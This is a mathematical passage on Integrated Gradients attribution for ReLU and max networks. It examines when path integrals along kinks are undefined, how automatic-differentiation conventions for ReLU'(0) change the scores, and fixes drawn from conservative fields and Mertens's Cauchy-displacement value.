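The diagonal x1 = x2 has no area, so max(x1, x2) is differentiable almost everywhere in the plane. Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas object that these conditions are not enough, for two reasons.

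Even with a single input, IG can give a score that doesn't match the change in output. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every point, so IG would give the input a score of 0 for a rise of 1. Neural networks avoid this problem because, unlike the staircase, they are Lipschitz continuous on any bounded set of inputs, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves.

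The other problem is that a path, such as the diagonal, can lie entirely where F has no gradient. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a gradient at almost every point of the input space, but a path has zero volume, so the theorem doesn't rule this out. Lerma and Lucas therefore require F to be differentiable at γ(t) for almost every t. The usual argument for completeness then works. Because F and the path are both Lipschitz, the output along the path is a Lipschitz function of t, so its total change equals the integral of its slope. At almost every t, the chain rule writes that slope as a sum of one term per input.

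Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a path method whenever the partial derivatives exist at almost every t. This condition is too weak for completeness, because the chain rule needs more than partial derivatives. Let F be the median of three inputs, which a ReLU network can compute as their sum minus the largest and the smallest. On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), F rises from 0 to 1. But changing only one input at the point (t, t, t) leaves the median at t, because the other two inputs are still t. All three partial derivatives therefore exist and equal zero, so the IG formula gives (0, 0, 0), which sums to 0 instead of 1. The median is not differentiable at these points, because its partial derivatives do not give its rate of change when all the inputs move together. Lerma and Lucas's condition excludes this case.

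### Kinks form a null set

Lundstrom and colleagues prove a lemma about networks built from max units and analytic layers, which include weighted sums and smooth activations such as the sigmoid. A ReLU is a max unit with 0 as one of its arguments. The lemma states that the box between baseline and input consists of an open region D, on which F is analytic, and the boundary of D, which has zero volume. In the example network, the box is the unit square, and the kinks of F inside it form the segment from (1, 1/2) to (0, 1).

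The proof goes through the network layer by layer. A single analytic layer has no kinks, and a single max unit has them only where its two arguments are equal, which is a flat surface without volume. Now suppose that the lemma holds for the outputs of the first k layers. If the next layer is analytic, its outputs are analytic wherever all its inputs are, so no new kinks appear. If the next layer takes the maximum of two outputs, F₁ and F₂, consider a point y where both are analytic:

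- If F₁(y) and F₂(y) differ, the larger one stays larger near y. The maximum equals that function there and is analytic.
- If F₁ and F₂ are equal throughout a small ball around y, the maximum equals both of them and is again analytic.
- If they are equal at y but not throughout any ball, y may be a new kink.

In the last case, F₁ − F₂ is an analytic function that is zero at y but not everywhere nearby. The zeros of such a function have zero volume. Countably many balls cover the region where F₁ and F₂ are analytic, and a countable union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume.

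Rademacher's theorem already implies that the points without a gradient have zero volume. The lemma adds that the good region is open and that F is analytic on it, so its gradient varies continuously there. The proof of the next theorem depends on this.

### Extending the path theorem

Lundstrom and colleagues extend their theorem about path averages to networks with ReLU and max units. Suppose a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP, and gives scores for such a network F. If almost every path, under the method's weights, spends zero time on the boundary of D, then the scores for F are the same weighted average of path methods that the method uses for smooth functions.

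IG puts all its weight on the straight line, so the condition applies only to that line. A method that averages over several paths can meet the condition where IG does not. For max(x1, x2) again, one such method gives equal weight to the paths (t, t²) and (t², t), neither of which stays on the diagonal. On (t, t²), x1 is larger between the endpoints, so it receives credit for the whole increase in the output. On (t², t), x2 receives that credit, so the average score is (1/2, 1/2).

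The 2022 version of the theorem requires the part of the path on the boundary of D to be a null set but does not specify a measure. If the measure were volume, every path would qualify, including the diagonal for max(x1, x2). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct this in their 2025 restatement by measuring time along the path.

The proof squeezes F between smooth functions. Fix a feature i, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of F, so every slope of F lies between −L and L.

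1. Let f be the slope of F in xᵢ on D, and set f = −L on the boundary of D. Because D is open and −L is the lowest possible value, there are continuous functions that approach f from below. Polynomials can replace these functions with an error that shrinks to zero, which gives polynomials fₘ that are always below f and converge to it.
2. Integrate fₘ in the direction of xᵢ to get a smooth function Fₘ whose slope in xᵢ is fₘ. The difference F − Fₘ never falls as xᵢ rises.
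3. It follows from NDP, together with linearity and dummy, that the score of feature i for F is at least its score for Fₘ. (If xᵢ falls from baseline to input, one first flips its direction.)
4. Fₘ is smooth, so its score is an average of path integrals of fₘ. As m grows, these converge to path integrals of the slope of F, provided that the paths spend no time on the boundary, where fₘ converges to −L instead.
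5. Repeat the argument with approximations from above, setting f = L on the boundary. This gives the opposite inequality, so the score for F equals the average of path integrals.

For max(x1, x2) on the diagonal, the two bounds differ. Even the best approximations from below give only a lower bound of 0 on the attribution IG's extension assigns to x1, and the best from above give only an upper bound of 1.

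### When a straight path can stay on a kink

The null-set lemma does not exclude a path that lies entirely on kinks. Piecewise-linear networks, which use only weighted sums, ReLUs and max units, allow a sharper argument because their kinks all lie in finitely many hyperplanes (flat surfaces of the form w·x + b = 0).

The pre-activation of a ReLU is the weighted sum plus bias that it receives. For a fixed set of active neurons in the earlier layers, it is an affine function w·x + b of the inputs. The ReLU can switch only where this function is zero, and those points form a hyperplane if w is nonzero. If w is zero, the pre-activation is constant and the ReLU doesn't switch. With N neurons there are at most 2ᴺ combinations of on and off, so at most N·2ᴺ hyperplanes contain all the kinks. The same argument works for a max unit, which switches where two affine functions are equal.

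The example network has five such lines. The hidden neurons switch between off and on at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1/2. The outer unit switches at x1 + 2·x2 = 2, x1 = 1 or x2 = 1, depending on which hidden neurons are on. F has kinks on only parts of these lines.

On the straight path from x′ to x, the function w·x + b takes the value

w·γ(t) + b = (1 − t)·(w·x′ + b) + t·(w·x + b).

This is affine in t, so it is zero for at most one value of t unless it is zero at both ends, in which case it is zero throughout. A straight path can therefore stay on a kink only if the kink's hyperplane contains both the baseline and the input. In the example network, the path meets the five lines at t = 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, and none of them contains both (0, 0) and (1, 1).

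For a fixed baseline, the inputs for which the path integral may not exist thus lie in finitely many hyperplanes and have zero volume. An input drawn from a distribution with a density has probability zero of being one of them. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) similarly assumes that, for neurons in general, the input to an activation function is very unlikely to fall exactly on a kink, even in floating-point arithmetic.

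Photographs do not follow such a distribution, however. Pixel values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, and neighbouring pixels are often exactly equal, as in an overexposed sky or a plain background. Take an edge filter that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) for two neighbouring pixels, with weights (1, −1) and no bias. On a flat patch both pixels have the same value c. With a black baseline the path is (tc, tc), and the pre-activation is

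tc − tc = 0

for every t. The hyperplane x1 = x2 contains both the baseline and the input, and the path never leaves it. If the rest of the network responds to this neuron, and no other neuron cancels its kink, IG has no value for either pixel. The same happens with any larger filter whose weights sum to zero, since a flat patch multiplies that sum by c. If later neurons have no bias and receive only the outputs of such filters, their pre-activations are zero along the whole path too.

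A tiny bias moves the kink off the path, but the scores then depend on the bias's sign. If the filter's output is the network's output, a bias of 0.001 keeps the filter on along the whole path, and it contributes c to the first pixel's score and −c to the second's. A bias of −0.001 keeps it off, and it contributes nothing to either. Both pairs of scores satisfy completeness because they sum to zero, the true change in output. After training, biases are rarely exactly zero and filter weights rarely sum to exactly zero, so a path that lies exactly on the kink is more likely with hand-designed filters. But if a network has a bias near zero, its scores depend just as heavily on the sign of that bias.

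### Kinks in the hidden layer

In its path form, conductance for F = G∘H uses H only through the speed hⱼ′(t) of the neuron's activation. In a piecewise-linear network, hⱼ is a piecewise-linear function of t, so hⱼ′(t) exists at all but finitely many t, even if the input path stays on a kink of H. On the flat patch, the edge filter's activation stays at zero, so its speed is zero, and its conductance is 0 when the network's output is this activation. In the same network, the two pixels' IG scores are undefined. The table of flows is also undefined because its entries need the filter's derivative with respect to each pixel separately.

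Conversely, IG can be defined for an input when conductance is undefined for the hidden neurons. Let h1 = h2 = ReLU(x) and G = max(h1, h2), with x going from 0 to 1. F equals x on this path, so IG gives x a score of 1. But the activations move along the diagonal, where G has no gradient, so neither neuron has a conductance. Layer integrated gradients is also undefined, because its path is the same diagonal.

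Checking the two endpoints is enough to establish that the integral exists for layer integrated gradients, whose path is straight, but not for conductance. Let h1 = h2 = ReLU(x), h3 = ReLU(x − 1/2) and G = ReLU(h1 − h2 − h3). As x goes from 0 to 1, the activations go from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1/2). The pre-activation of G is −1/2 at the end, so the kink's hyperplane does not contain both endpoints. But h3 and h1 − h2 are both zero until x = 1/2, so the curve of activations stays on the kink for half the path while h1 and h2 are changing, and conductance is undefined. The straight path leaves the kink immediately, and layer integrated gradients gives every neuron a score of zero.

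### Attributions near a kink

IG is defined on both sides of a problematic input, but its values on the two sides can be far apart. Lundstrom and colleagues show this with F = |x1 − x2|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). The baseline is (0, 0), and the two inputs are ε apart, on opposite sides of the diagonal.

| Input | F along the path | Slope in x1 | IG of x1 | IG of x2 |
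|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1 + ε/2) | x2 − x1 | −1 | −1 | 1 + ε/2 |
| (1, 1 − ε/2) | x1 − x2 | 1 | 1 | −(1 − ε/2) |

The printed proof swaps the two scores of x1, but this does not affect the conclusion. The score changes by 2 however small ε is, although the output is ε/2 at both inputs. No fixed multiple of ε can bound a change of 2 for every ε, so IG is not Lipschitz continuous in the input.

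For piecewise-linear networks, the path integral jumps only at inputs whose path runs along a kink for some stretch. If the path to x does not, almost every point on it lies inside a linear region. A small enough change in x keeps the corresponding point in the same region, where the gradient is the same. Since the gradients are bounded, the integral changes continuously.

Continuous scores can still be very sensitive to the input. Let F = |x1 − x2 + 0.01|, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1 + s). The term inside the bars equals 0.01 − ts on the path. If s is at most 0.01, this term never becomes negative, and x1 has a score of 1. For larger s, it changes sign at t = 0.01/s, and the score of x1 is 0.02/s − 1. When x2 goes from 1.01 to 1.02, the score of x1 falls from 1 to 0, and at x2 = 1.1 it is −0.8. No path in this example stays on a kink. Explanations can therefore be unstable even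 though the exact case, in which a path stays on a kink, has zero volume.

For smooth networks Lundstrom and colleagues prove a bound. Suppose the gradient of F is itself Lipschitz with constant L, no slope in xᵢ exceeds M in size, and feature i ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ. Then IGᵢ is Lipschitz with a constant of at most

M + |aᵢ − bᵢ|·L/2.

The score can change in two ways, one for each term. First, moving the input by a distance d changes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ by at most d, and this change multiplies an average slope of at most M. Second, the slopes along the path change. The point at time t moves by td, so the slope there changes by at most Ltd, which averages Ld/2 over the path. This average multiplies a distance of at most |aᵢ − bᵢ|. A ReLU network with any kinks has no finite L, because its slope changes by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance across a kink.

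Current work on stable attributions still assumes a Lipschitz gradient. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) do so in the main stability theorem of *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method divides each small change in output along the path among the features in proportion to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the slope in feature i and a larger τ makes the shares more even. They report that it is on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, in tests that include ResNet101, which has ReLUs.

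The max function shows how the method gains stability. Just off the diagonal, the slopes are 1 for the larger input and 0 for the smaller. With τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues found effective, the shares are about 0.58 and 0.42. Crossing the diagonal swaps them, so each score jumps by about 0.17, compared with 1 for IG. But the method also gives x2 a share of 0.42 when F = x1, which violates the dummy axiom. The method still satisfies completeness because the shares always sum to 1.

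### Smooth approximations of a ReLU network

Since kinks cause these difficulties, one might replace every ReLU with a smooth function and compute IG for the resulting network. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the softplus,

s_α(z) = ln(1 + exp(αz))/α,

which approaches ReLU(z) as α grows. The gap is largest at z = 0, where it is ln(2)/α. Let F_α be the network F with a softplus in place of each ReLU. They prove that the IG scores of F_α converge to those of F if the straight path spends almost all its time in an open set where F is locally analytic and the gradients of F_α converge to the gradient of F. This set fills the whole input space except for a part with zero volume.

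As α grows, the slope of the softplus, 1/(1 + exp(−αz)), converges to 1 for positive z and to 0 for negative z, matching the slope of a ReLU, but at z = 0 it is 1/2 for every α. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn work through the layers to show that the gradient of F_α therefore converges at almost every input. This holds even if a neuron's pre-activation is zero throughout a small ball, because the gradient of the pre-activation then converges to zero, and multiplying it by 1/2 still gives zero in the limit. The slope of a softplus never exceeds 1, so the gradients of F_α stay bounded as α grows, and their integral therefore converges too.

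Convergence is fast in the example network. With α = 100, the score of x1 is within a millionth of 1/3. The slope of the outer unit rises gradually around t = 2/3 instead of jumping there, but the excess slope before that point offsets the shortfall after it.

The result also connects the ReLU scores with the axioms for smooth functions, because the scores of F are the limit of the scores of F_α. Since F_α is analytic, completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity determine its scores. The characterization by monomials is less useful here because the Taylor series of a softplus around z = 0 converges only for |z| < π/α, a range that shrinks as the approximation improves. Beyond that range the Taylor polynomials diverge, so their IG scores cannot converge to those of the softplus.

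The convergence theorem does not cover the flat patch or max(x1, x2) on the diagonal. In both cases the original network's IG is undefined, so there is no value to converge to, although software still returns a number.

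## Attribution when the path runs along a kink

On a path that stays on a kink, IG can be undefined, but a program that computes IG still returns a score for every input. The program gets its gradients from automatic differentiation, which multiplies together the derivatives of a network's elementary operations. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the software library substitutes a fixed number there. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, note that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all set ReLU′(0) = 0. On such a path, the scores depend on this convention and on how the programmer wrote the function.

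### One function, several answers

For max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path runs along the diagonal, where x1 − x2 is always zero. The table gives the scores for three programs that compute the maximum, with the usual convention for ReLU′(0) and with ReLU′(0) = s for arbitrary s.

| Program for max(x1, x2) | Scores if ReLU′(0) = 0 | Scores if ReLU′(0) = s |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 | (0, 1) | (s, 1 − s) |
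| ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 | (1, 0) | (1 − s, s) |
| (x1 + x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1))/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

In the last program, the two ReLUs add up to the absolute value of x1 − x2. With s = 0, every ReLU contributes zero to the gradient, so only the linear terms receive credit. Implementation invariance fails because three programs for the same function receive three different pairs of scores. The programs that give (0, 1) and (1, 0) also violate symmetry, since the maximum is symmetric in x1 and x2 and both inputs rise from 0 to 1.

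The dummy axiom fails too. Consider

F(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) − x1 + 2·x2.

Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the ReLU terms add up to x1 − x2, and F is x2. On the diagonal, software takes the derivative of both ReLUs to be 0 and differentiates only −x1 + 2·x2, which gives the scores (−1, 2). The input x1 receives −1 even though it has no effect on F. This negative score also violates NDP, because F never falls when an input rises.

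Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, give a general recipe for such cases. Their program

zero(t) = ReLU(−t) + t − ReLU(t)

outputs 0 for every t, but TensorFlow returns a slope of 1 at t = 0. Adding c·zero(x1 − x2) to a program leaves its function unchanged. On the diagonal, however, it adds c to the score of x1 and subtracts c from the score of x2. The program for x2 above is an example with c = −1. Any two numbers that sum to the change in output are therefore possible scores on this path.

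Bolte and Pauwels conclude that automatic differentiation acts on programs, not functions. They prove that no nontrivial derivative defined for functions can include everything that automatic differentiation returns. Because of the multiples of zero(t), such a derivative would have to include every number c at t = 0.

No choice of the slope s at zero solves the problem. The identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z requires 2s = 1, so s must be 1/2. With that value, all three programs for the maximum give (1/2, 1/2), and the program for x2 gives (0, 1). But ReLU(ReLU(z)) is the same function as ReLU(z), and automatic differentiation gives it a slope of s² at zero, which equals s only if s is 0 or 1.

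### Zeros that come from rounding

Rounding alone can also make a pre-activation zero. Suppose a filter has weights 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, and its three pixels all equal 1. Adding the terms from left to right gives exactly 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the ReLU's gradient is zero for every pixel. In 64-bit arithmetic the sum is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is positive, so the gradient is (0.1, 0.2, −0.3).

Bertoin and colleagues studied how often such zeros matter in training, which uses gradients with respect to a network's weights. In exact arithmetic the choice of ReLU′(0) should make no difference, because the set of weights where it changes the gradient has zero volume. The researchers trained two copies of a network on handwritten digits, with the same initial weights and data batches, setting ReLU′(0) to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. In 32-bit arithmetic the copies stayed identical until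 step 65, when a pre-activation was exactly zero and they diverged. In 64-bit arithmetic they did not diverge.

They also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers and compared the gradients for the two conventions on every batch.

| Precision | Sets of weights with at least one affected batch | Affected share of all batches and weights | Median relative change where affected |
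|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% | 117 |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% | 25 |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last column divides the size of the change by the size of the gradient computed with ReLU′(0) = 0. Rounding to zero is therefore rare in any one batch, but it can change the gradient drastically.

These figures do not show how often IG is affected, since IG uses gradients with respect to the inputs. A zero caused by rounding may also affect only one point on the path, but on a flat patch x1 − x2 is exactly zero at every point, and higher precision does not change that. Bolte and Pauwels prove that training from random initial weights avoids, with probability 1, the false stationary points that automatic differentiation creates. That result does not help here, because a black baseline and a flat patch are not random.

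Bertoin and colleagues found training most stable with ReLU′(0) = 0. When they trained VGG11, an image classifier, without batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's activations), test accuracy fell if they set ReLU′(0) more than about 0.1 away from zero. This result supports using the convention in training, but it isn't evidence that the convention divides credit correctly.

### Why the scores still add up

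The scores sum to the change in output in all the examples on the diagonal. This holds for every piecewise-linear network and every value of s. To prove it, let z(t) be the pre-activation of a ReLU along the path and a(t) = ReLU(z(t)) its activation.

1. While z(t) is positive, a′(t) = z′(t), and while z(t) is negative, a′(t) = 0. Software uses the correct slopes, 1 and 0.
2. Since z(t) is piecewise linear, it is zero either at isolated moments or for whole stretches of time. There are finitely many isolated moments, and they do not affect an integral.
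3. During a stretch where z(t) stays at zero, z′(t) = 0 and a′(t) = 0. Software multiplies s by z′(t), which gives s × 0 = 0. This is correct for every s.
4. Weighted sums have ordinary derivatives. If the rates of change are correct in one layer, they are therefore correct in the next, and so on up to the output. With g(t) as the software's gradient at γ(t), this means that

   Σᵢ gᵢ(t) · γᵢ′(t) = d/dt F(γ(t)) for almost every t.

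5. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores on the left and F(x) − F(x′) on the right.

Backpropagation, the form of automatic differentiation that libraries use to train networks, multiplies the same factors from the output back to the inputs, so it gives the same result.

The proof holds even if s is not a sensible slope. With s = 1,000,000, the program ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives the scores (1,000,000, −999,999), which still sum to 1. The usual check of an IG computation compares the sum of the scores with the change in output, so it cannot detect this problem.

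Software can even satisfy completeness where the exact IG formula does not. For the median of three inputs on the diagonal, the formula gives (0, 0, 0), although the median rises by 1. A ReLU program can compute the median by subtracting the maximum and the minimum from the sum of the inputs. If it finds the maximum and the minimum by comparing x1 with x2 first and then the result with x3, it can assign the whole slope of both to x3. The scores are then (1, 1, −1), which sum to 1, but the −1 violates NDP.

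Linearity also holds for programs, because the gradient that the software computes for a weighted sum of two programs is the weighted sum of the gradients it computes for each. Sensitivity(a) again follows from completeness.

### Conservative fields

Bolte and Pauwels (2019) prove a more general version of this result in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*. A conservative field assigns to each point x a nonempty, compact set D(x) of possible gradients, which must contain every limit of possible gradients at points approaching x. The defining condition is that integrating these gradients around any closed loop gives zero, as it does for ordinary gradients, whichever element one picks from each set.

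They show that this is equivalent to a chain rule. For every absolutely continuous curve x(t), meaning one that can be recovered by integrating its velocity,

d/dt F(x(t)) = v · x′(t) for every v in D(x(t)),

at almost every t. For max(x1, x2), the possible gradients on the diagonal include (s, 1 − s) for every s between 0 and 1. A path along the diagonal has velocity (1, 1), and

(s, 1 − s) · (1, 1) = 1,

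which is the correct rate for every s. The path (t, 1 − t) crosses the diagonal with velocity (1, −1). The product is then 2s − 1, which does depend on s, but the path is on the diagonal only at t = 1/2. The chain rule allows such exceptions at isolated moments.

Bolte and Pauwels prove that multiplying conservative fields for successive layers gives a conservative field for the whole network. The output of automatic differentiation therefore obeys the chain rule, and its integral along a straight line equals the change in the network's output. The theorem covers networks with ReLUs, max units, sigmoids and many other activations. The layer functions must be Lipschitz on bounded sets and meet a further condition that excludes pathological cases. Most Lipschitz functions, in a technical sense of "most", have no conservative field, but those in common use do.

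Another of their theorems explains why the total attribution is still determined even though its split between the inputs is not. It divides the input space into smooth pieces, such as the diagonal and the two regions beside it. On each piece, all possible gradients have the same component along the piece, and only the perpendicular component can vary. On the diagonal, the two slopes always add up to 1, but their difference can take many values. The rate at which the output changes along the path depends only on the sum, whereas the individual scores also depend on the difference.

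### Hidden neurons on a kink

The same proof shows that total conductance needs no convention when the kink is in H, the first half of the network. Let u = ReLU(x1 − x2), v = ReLU(x2) and F = u + v, which equals max(x1, x2) when x2 is not negative. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the flows are:

| | Through u | Through v | IG score from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | s | 0 | s |
| x2 | −s | 1 | 1 − s |
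| Total conductance | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The input scores depend on s, but the conductances of u and v do not. The activation of u stays at zero along the whole path, so its speed is zero and u receives no credit. The finite-step formula of Shrikumar and colleagues does not depend on s, because it uses the change in each activation and never differentiates H.

A score for part of the input does need the individual flows. The patch method of Lundstrom and colleagues estimates them from small changes to the patch. If the patch is x1, a small increase turns u on, and the method assigns u a score of 1. If the patch is x2, a small increase leaves u off, and the score is 0. The two scores add up to 1, but u has a conductance of 0. They differ because the method uses the slope on only one side of the kink. Their recommended check against total conductance would reveal the discrepancy.

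Kinks in G are a more serious problem. In the earlier example with h1 = h2 = ReLU(x) and G = max(h1, h2), software gives conductances of (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1/2, 1/2), depending on which of the three forms the program uses for G. G and H are the same functions in all three cases, so the restated form of implementation invariance, which requires the same scores for the same G and H, also fails. Layer integrated gradients gives the same scores as conductance for each form.

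Bolte and Pauwels warn that every output of one operation may be a point where the next operation has no derivative. The ordinary chain rule then has no meaning, even for a typical input. In this example, this happens for every positive x. Conductance still satisfies completeness, because the chain rule for conservative fields also holds along bent curves.

### Smoothing the ReLU

One possible remedy is to replace each ReLU with a softplus, compute IG, and take the limit as the softplus approaches ReLU. The convergence theorem of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn does not apply here, but the limits are easy to calculate for the maximum. Since the softplus s_α has slope 1/2 at zero for every α, the programs ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 and ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 both give (1/2, 1/2). The program for x2 gives the correct scores (0, 1), because s_α(z) − s_α(−z) is exactly z.

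But smoothing does not restore implementation invariance. A ReLU leaves the output of another ReLU unchanged, so

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) + x2

is also the maximum. After smoothing, the inner unit has a slope of 1/2 and an output of ln(2)/α. The outer unit's slope at that value is

1/(1 + exp(−α · ln(2)/α)) = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

The product of the slopes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so the scores are (1/3, 2/3). These scores are the same for every α, so they are also the limit. With k ReLUs in succession, the slopes are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product is 1/(k + 1). Adding units that have no effect on the original function can therefore make the share of x1 arbitrarily small.

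The dummy axiom can fail in the same way. The program

x2 + ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

computes x2, but its smoothed versions give x1 a score of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. Each smoothed network depends slightly on x1. As α grows, the effect on the output disappears, but the slope on the diagonal does not.

The limit also depends on which smooth function one chooses. A softplus shifted to the right by b/α still approaches the ReLU, but its slope at zero is 1/(1 + exp(b)). Varying b can therefore give x1 any share strictly between 0 and 1 in ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2.

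### Averaging over small displacements

A better remedy is to use the gradients next to the kink instead of at it, because those gradients do not depend on the program. This requires a way to weight the regions on different sides. A simple one is to raise and lower each input in turn and average the two slopes. For max(x1, x2) on the diagonal, raising x1 gives a slope of 1 and lowering it gives 0, so each input receives 1/2. But for max(x1, x2, x3) on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), each input also receives 1/2, so the scores sum to 3/2 although the output rises by only 1.

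Cooperative game theorists met this problem when they extended the Aumann–Shapley value, the basis of the cost-sharing rule behind IG. One standard case is a glove market with n kinds of glove, where a complete set needs one of each. A group's gloves are worth the smallest of its n quantities, so the market has the same kind of kink as the maximum. *Value on a class of non-differentiable market games* (1981) proved that a unique value exists for these markets when n is fixed and no one owns more than one kind.

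Mertens (1983), in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case*, gave a solution for a much larger class. The method takes the derivative at a small random displacement from the diagonal and averages over the displacements. In the notation used for IG, let aᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ be the distance that feature i moves. The calculation for a piecewise-linear function has four steps:

1. Draw independent random numbers X₁, …, Xₙ from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails.
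2. From each point γ(t) on the path, take a tiny step in the direction (a₁X₁, …, aₙXₙ).
3. Record the slope of F in xᵢ in the linear region that this step enters, and average it over t.
4. Average the result over the random draws and multiply by aᵢ.

For max(x1, x2), the step enters the region where x1 is larger exactly when X₁ > X₂, which happens with probability 1/2, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2) for every program. With three inputs, each is the largest with probability 1/3, and the scores sum to 1. The function x2 has the same gradient on both sides of the diagonal, so x1 receives zero.

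Completeness follows from the chain rule for conservative fields. Each neighbouring region's gradient gives the correct rate of change along the path, and so does their average.

The Cauchy distribution matters when more than two regions meet. Suppose x3 in max(x1, x2, x3) is the sum of two inputs, y1 and y2, each rising from 0 to 1/2. Splitting an input in two should not change its total share, which was 1/3. The displacement of y1 + y2 is (X₃ + X₄)/2, and the average of two independent standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy, so the pair receives 1/3. With normally distributed displacements, the average would vary less than a single variable, and the pair would receive only about 0.304. Mertens remarks that different finite approximations of a game can give quite different values, as different smooth versions of a ReLU do here. Symmetry between players nevertheless rules out the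 normal distribution and leaves a single answer.

The value that Mertens constructed covers all games built from finitely many measures (roughly, the sizes of different groups of players) by algebraic operations, maxima and minima. These include the games one can define with ReLU networks whose output is zero at the baseline. Mertens proved only a weak form of uniqueness, namely that no other distribution of displacements gives a value. Haimanko proved a stronger result for cost sharing. Exactly one method satisfies the following five axioms:

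- **Cost sharing.** The charges add up to the cost, as in completeness.
- **Additivity.** The charges for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the separate charges.
- **Rescaling invariance.** A change of units does not alter the charges.
- **Monotonicity.** If f − g never falls as quantities rise, no charge under f is smaller than the corresponding charge under g.
- **Consistency.** Splitting a good into parts that affect the cost only through their total leaves the price per unit unchanged.

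The result holds for two classes of cost functions, both with zero cost when all quantities are zero. The first contains nondecreasing, continuous piecewise-linear functions. The second contains convex Lipschitz functions whose slope in any nonnegative direction does not fall when all quantities grow in proportion. The proof expresses each price as an average of slopes near the diagonal. The axioms require this average to treat all moments t equally, and consistency requires the displacements to be Cauchy.

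Additivity extends the uniqueness result to ReLU networks whose output can decrease. We add a linear function to the network, then subtract that function's scores from the scores of the sum, as in the proof of the theorem about monotone paths.

This gives layer integrated gradients a unique extension to kinks in G, because its path is straight. Haimanko's theorem does not apply to conductance, because conductance's path can bend and depends on more than G and the endpoints.

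One can shift the whole path by a small random displacement, run ordinary IG, and average the results over several shifts. The shifted path almost never stays on a kink, so the software's convention no longer affects the result. If only two regions meet along the path, a shift and its mirror image are enough, since they lie on opposite sides of the kink.

However, the method does not make the scores stable. For max(x1, x2), the score of x1 is 1/2 at the input (1, 1) but 0 at (1, 1.001).

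### Activations that jump

All these results assume that activations are continuous. JumpReLU, an activation used in some sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express a layer's activations with many units, few of them active at once), is not. It outputs zero up to a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, its output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, but half of that rise happens in a jump at x = 0.5. The slope is 0 before the jump and 1 after it, so

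IG = ∫₀^0.5 0 dx + ∫_0.5^1 1 dx = 0.5.

Completeness fails because the integral misses the jump of 0.5. Assigning a finite slope at the threshold does not help, because the path is at the threshold for only an instant. Adding more points to the numerical sum does not help either. The theory of conservative fields does not apply, because a function with a jump is not Lipschitz.

The game-theoretic approach can deal with jumps. Mertens includes majority games, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has enough votes and 0 otherwise. The method compares the function at two points a small distance apart, integrates the difference, and only then lets the distance shrink. For a single input that goes from 0 to 1, this gives

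(1/2τ) · ∫₀¹ [f(t + τ) − f(t − τ)] dt.

The two terms mostly cancel, leaving the average of f near 1 minus the average of f near 0. As τ shrinks, this difference approaches f(1) − f(0). For JumpReLU the result is 1, as completeness requires. IG loses the jump because it takes the limit before integrating.

With several inputs, the same calculation divides a jump in proportion to how much each input moves the unit's pre-activation. If the pre-activation is w·x + b and the output jumps by J when it crosses the threshold, input i receives

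J · wᵢaᵢ / Σₖ wₖaₖ.

For example, let F = JumpReLU((x1 + 3·x2)/4), again with a threshold of 0.5 and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Ordinary IG gives (0.125, 0.375). The jump of 0.5 adds the same amounts, so the corrected scores are (0.25, 0.75), which sum to 1. The formula fails if the denominator is zero, because the path then does not cross the threshold. When several units jump at once, Mertens's average over displacements determines how they share the credit.

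For hidden neurons, the effect depends on where the jump occurs. Let h = JumpReLU(x) be the only hidden neuron, with x going from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1 for both choices of G in the table.

| G(h) | Conductance integral | Finite-step conductance, many steps | Layer integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| h² | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |

The conductance integral misses the jump in h. The finite-step formula includes it, because it uses the neuron's actual change in activation. But the formula multiplies the whole jump by the gradient of G just after the jump. This is correct for G = h, whose gradient is constant. For G = h², the gradient just after the jump is 1, so the formula assigns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to a jump that raises the output by 0.25. Using more steps does not reduce this error.

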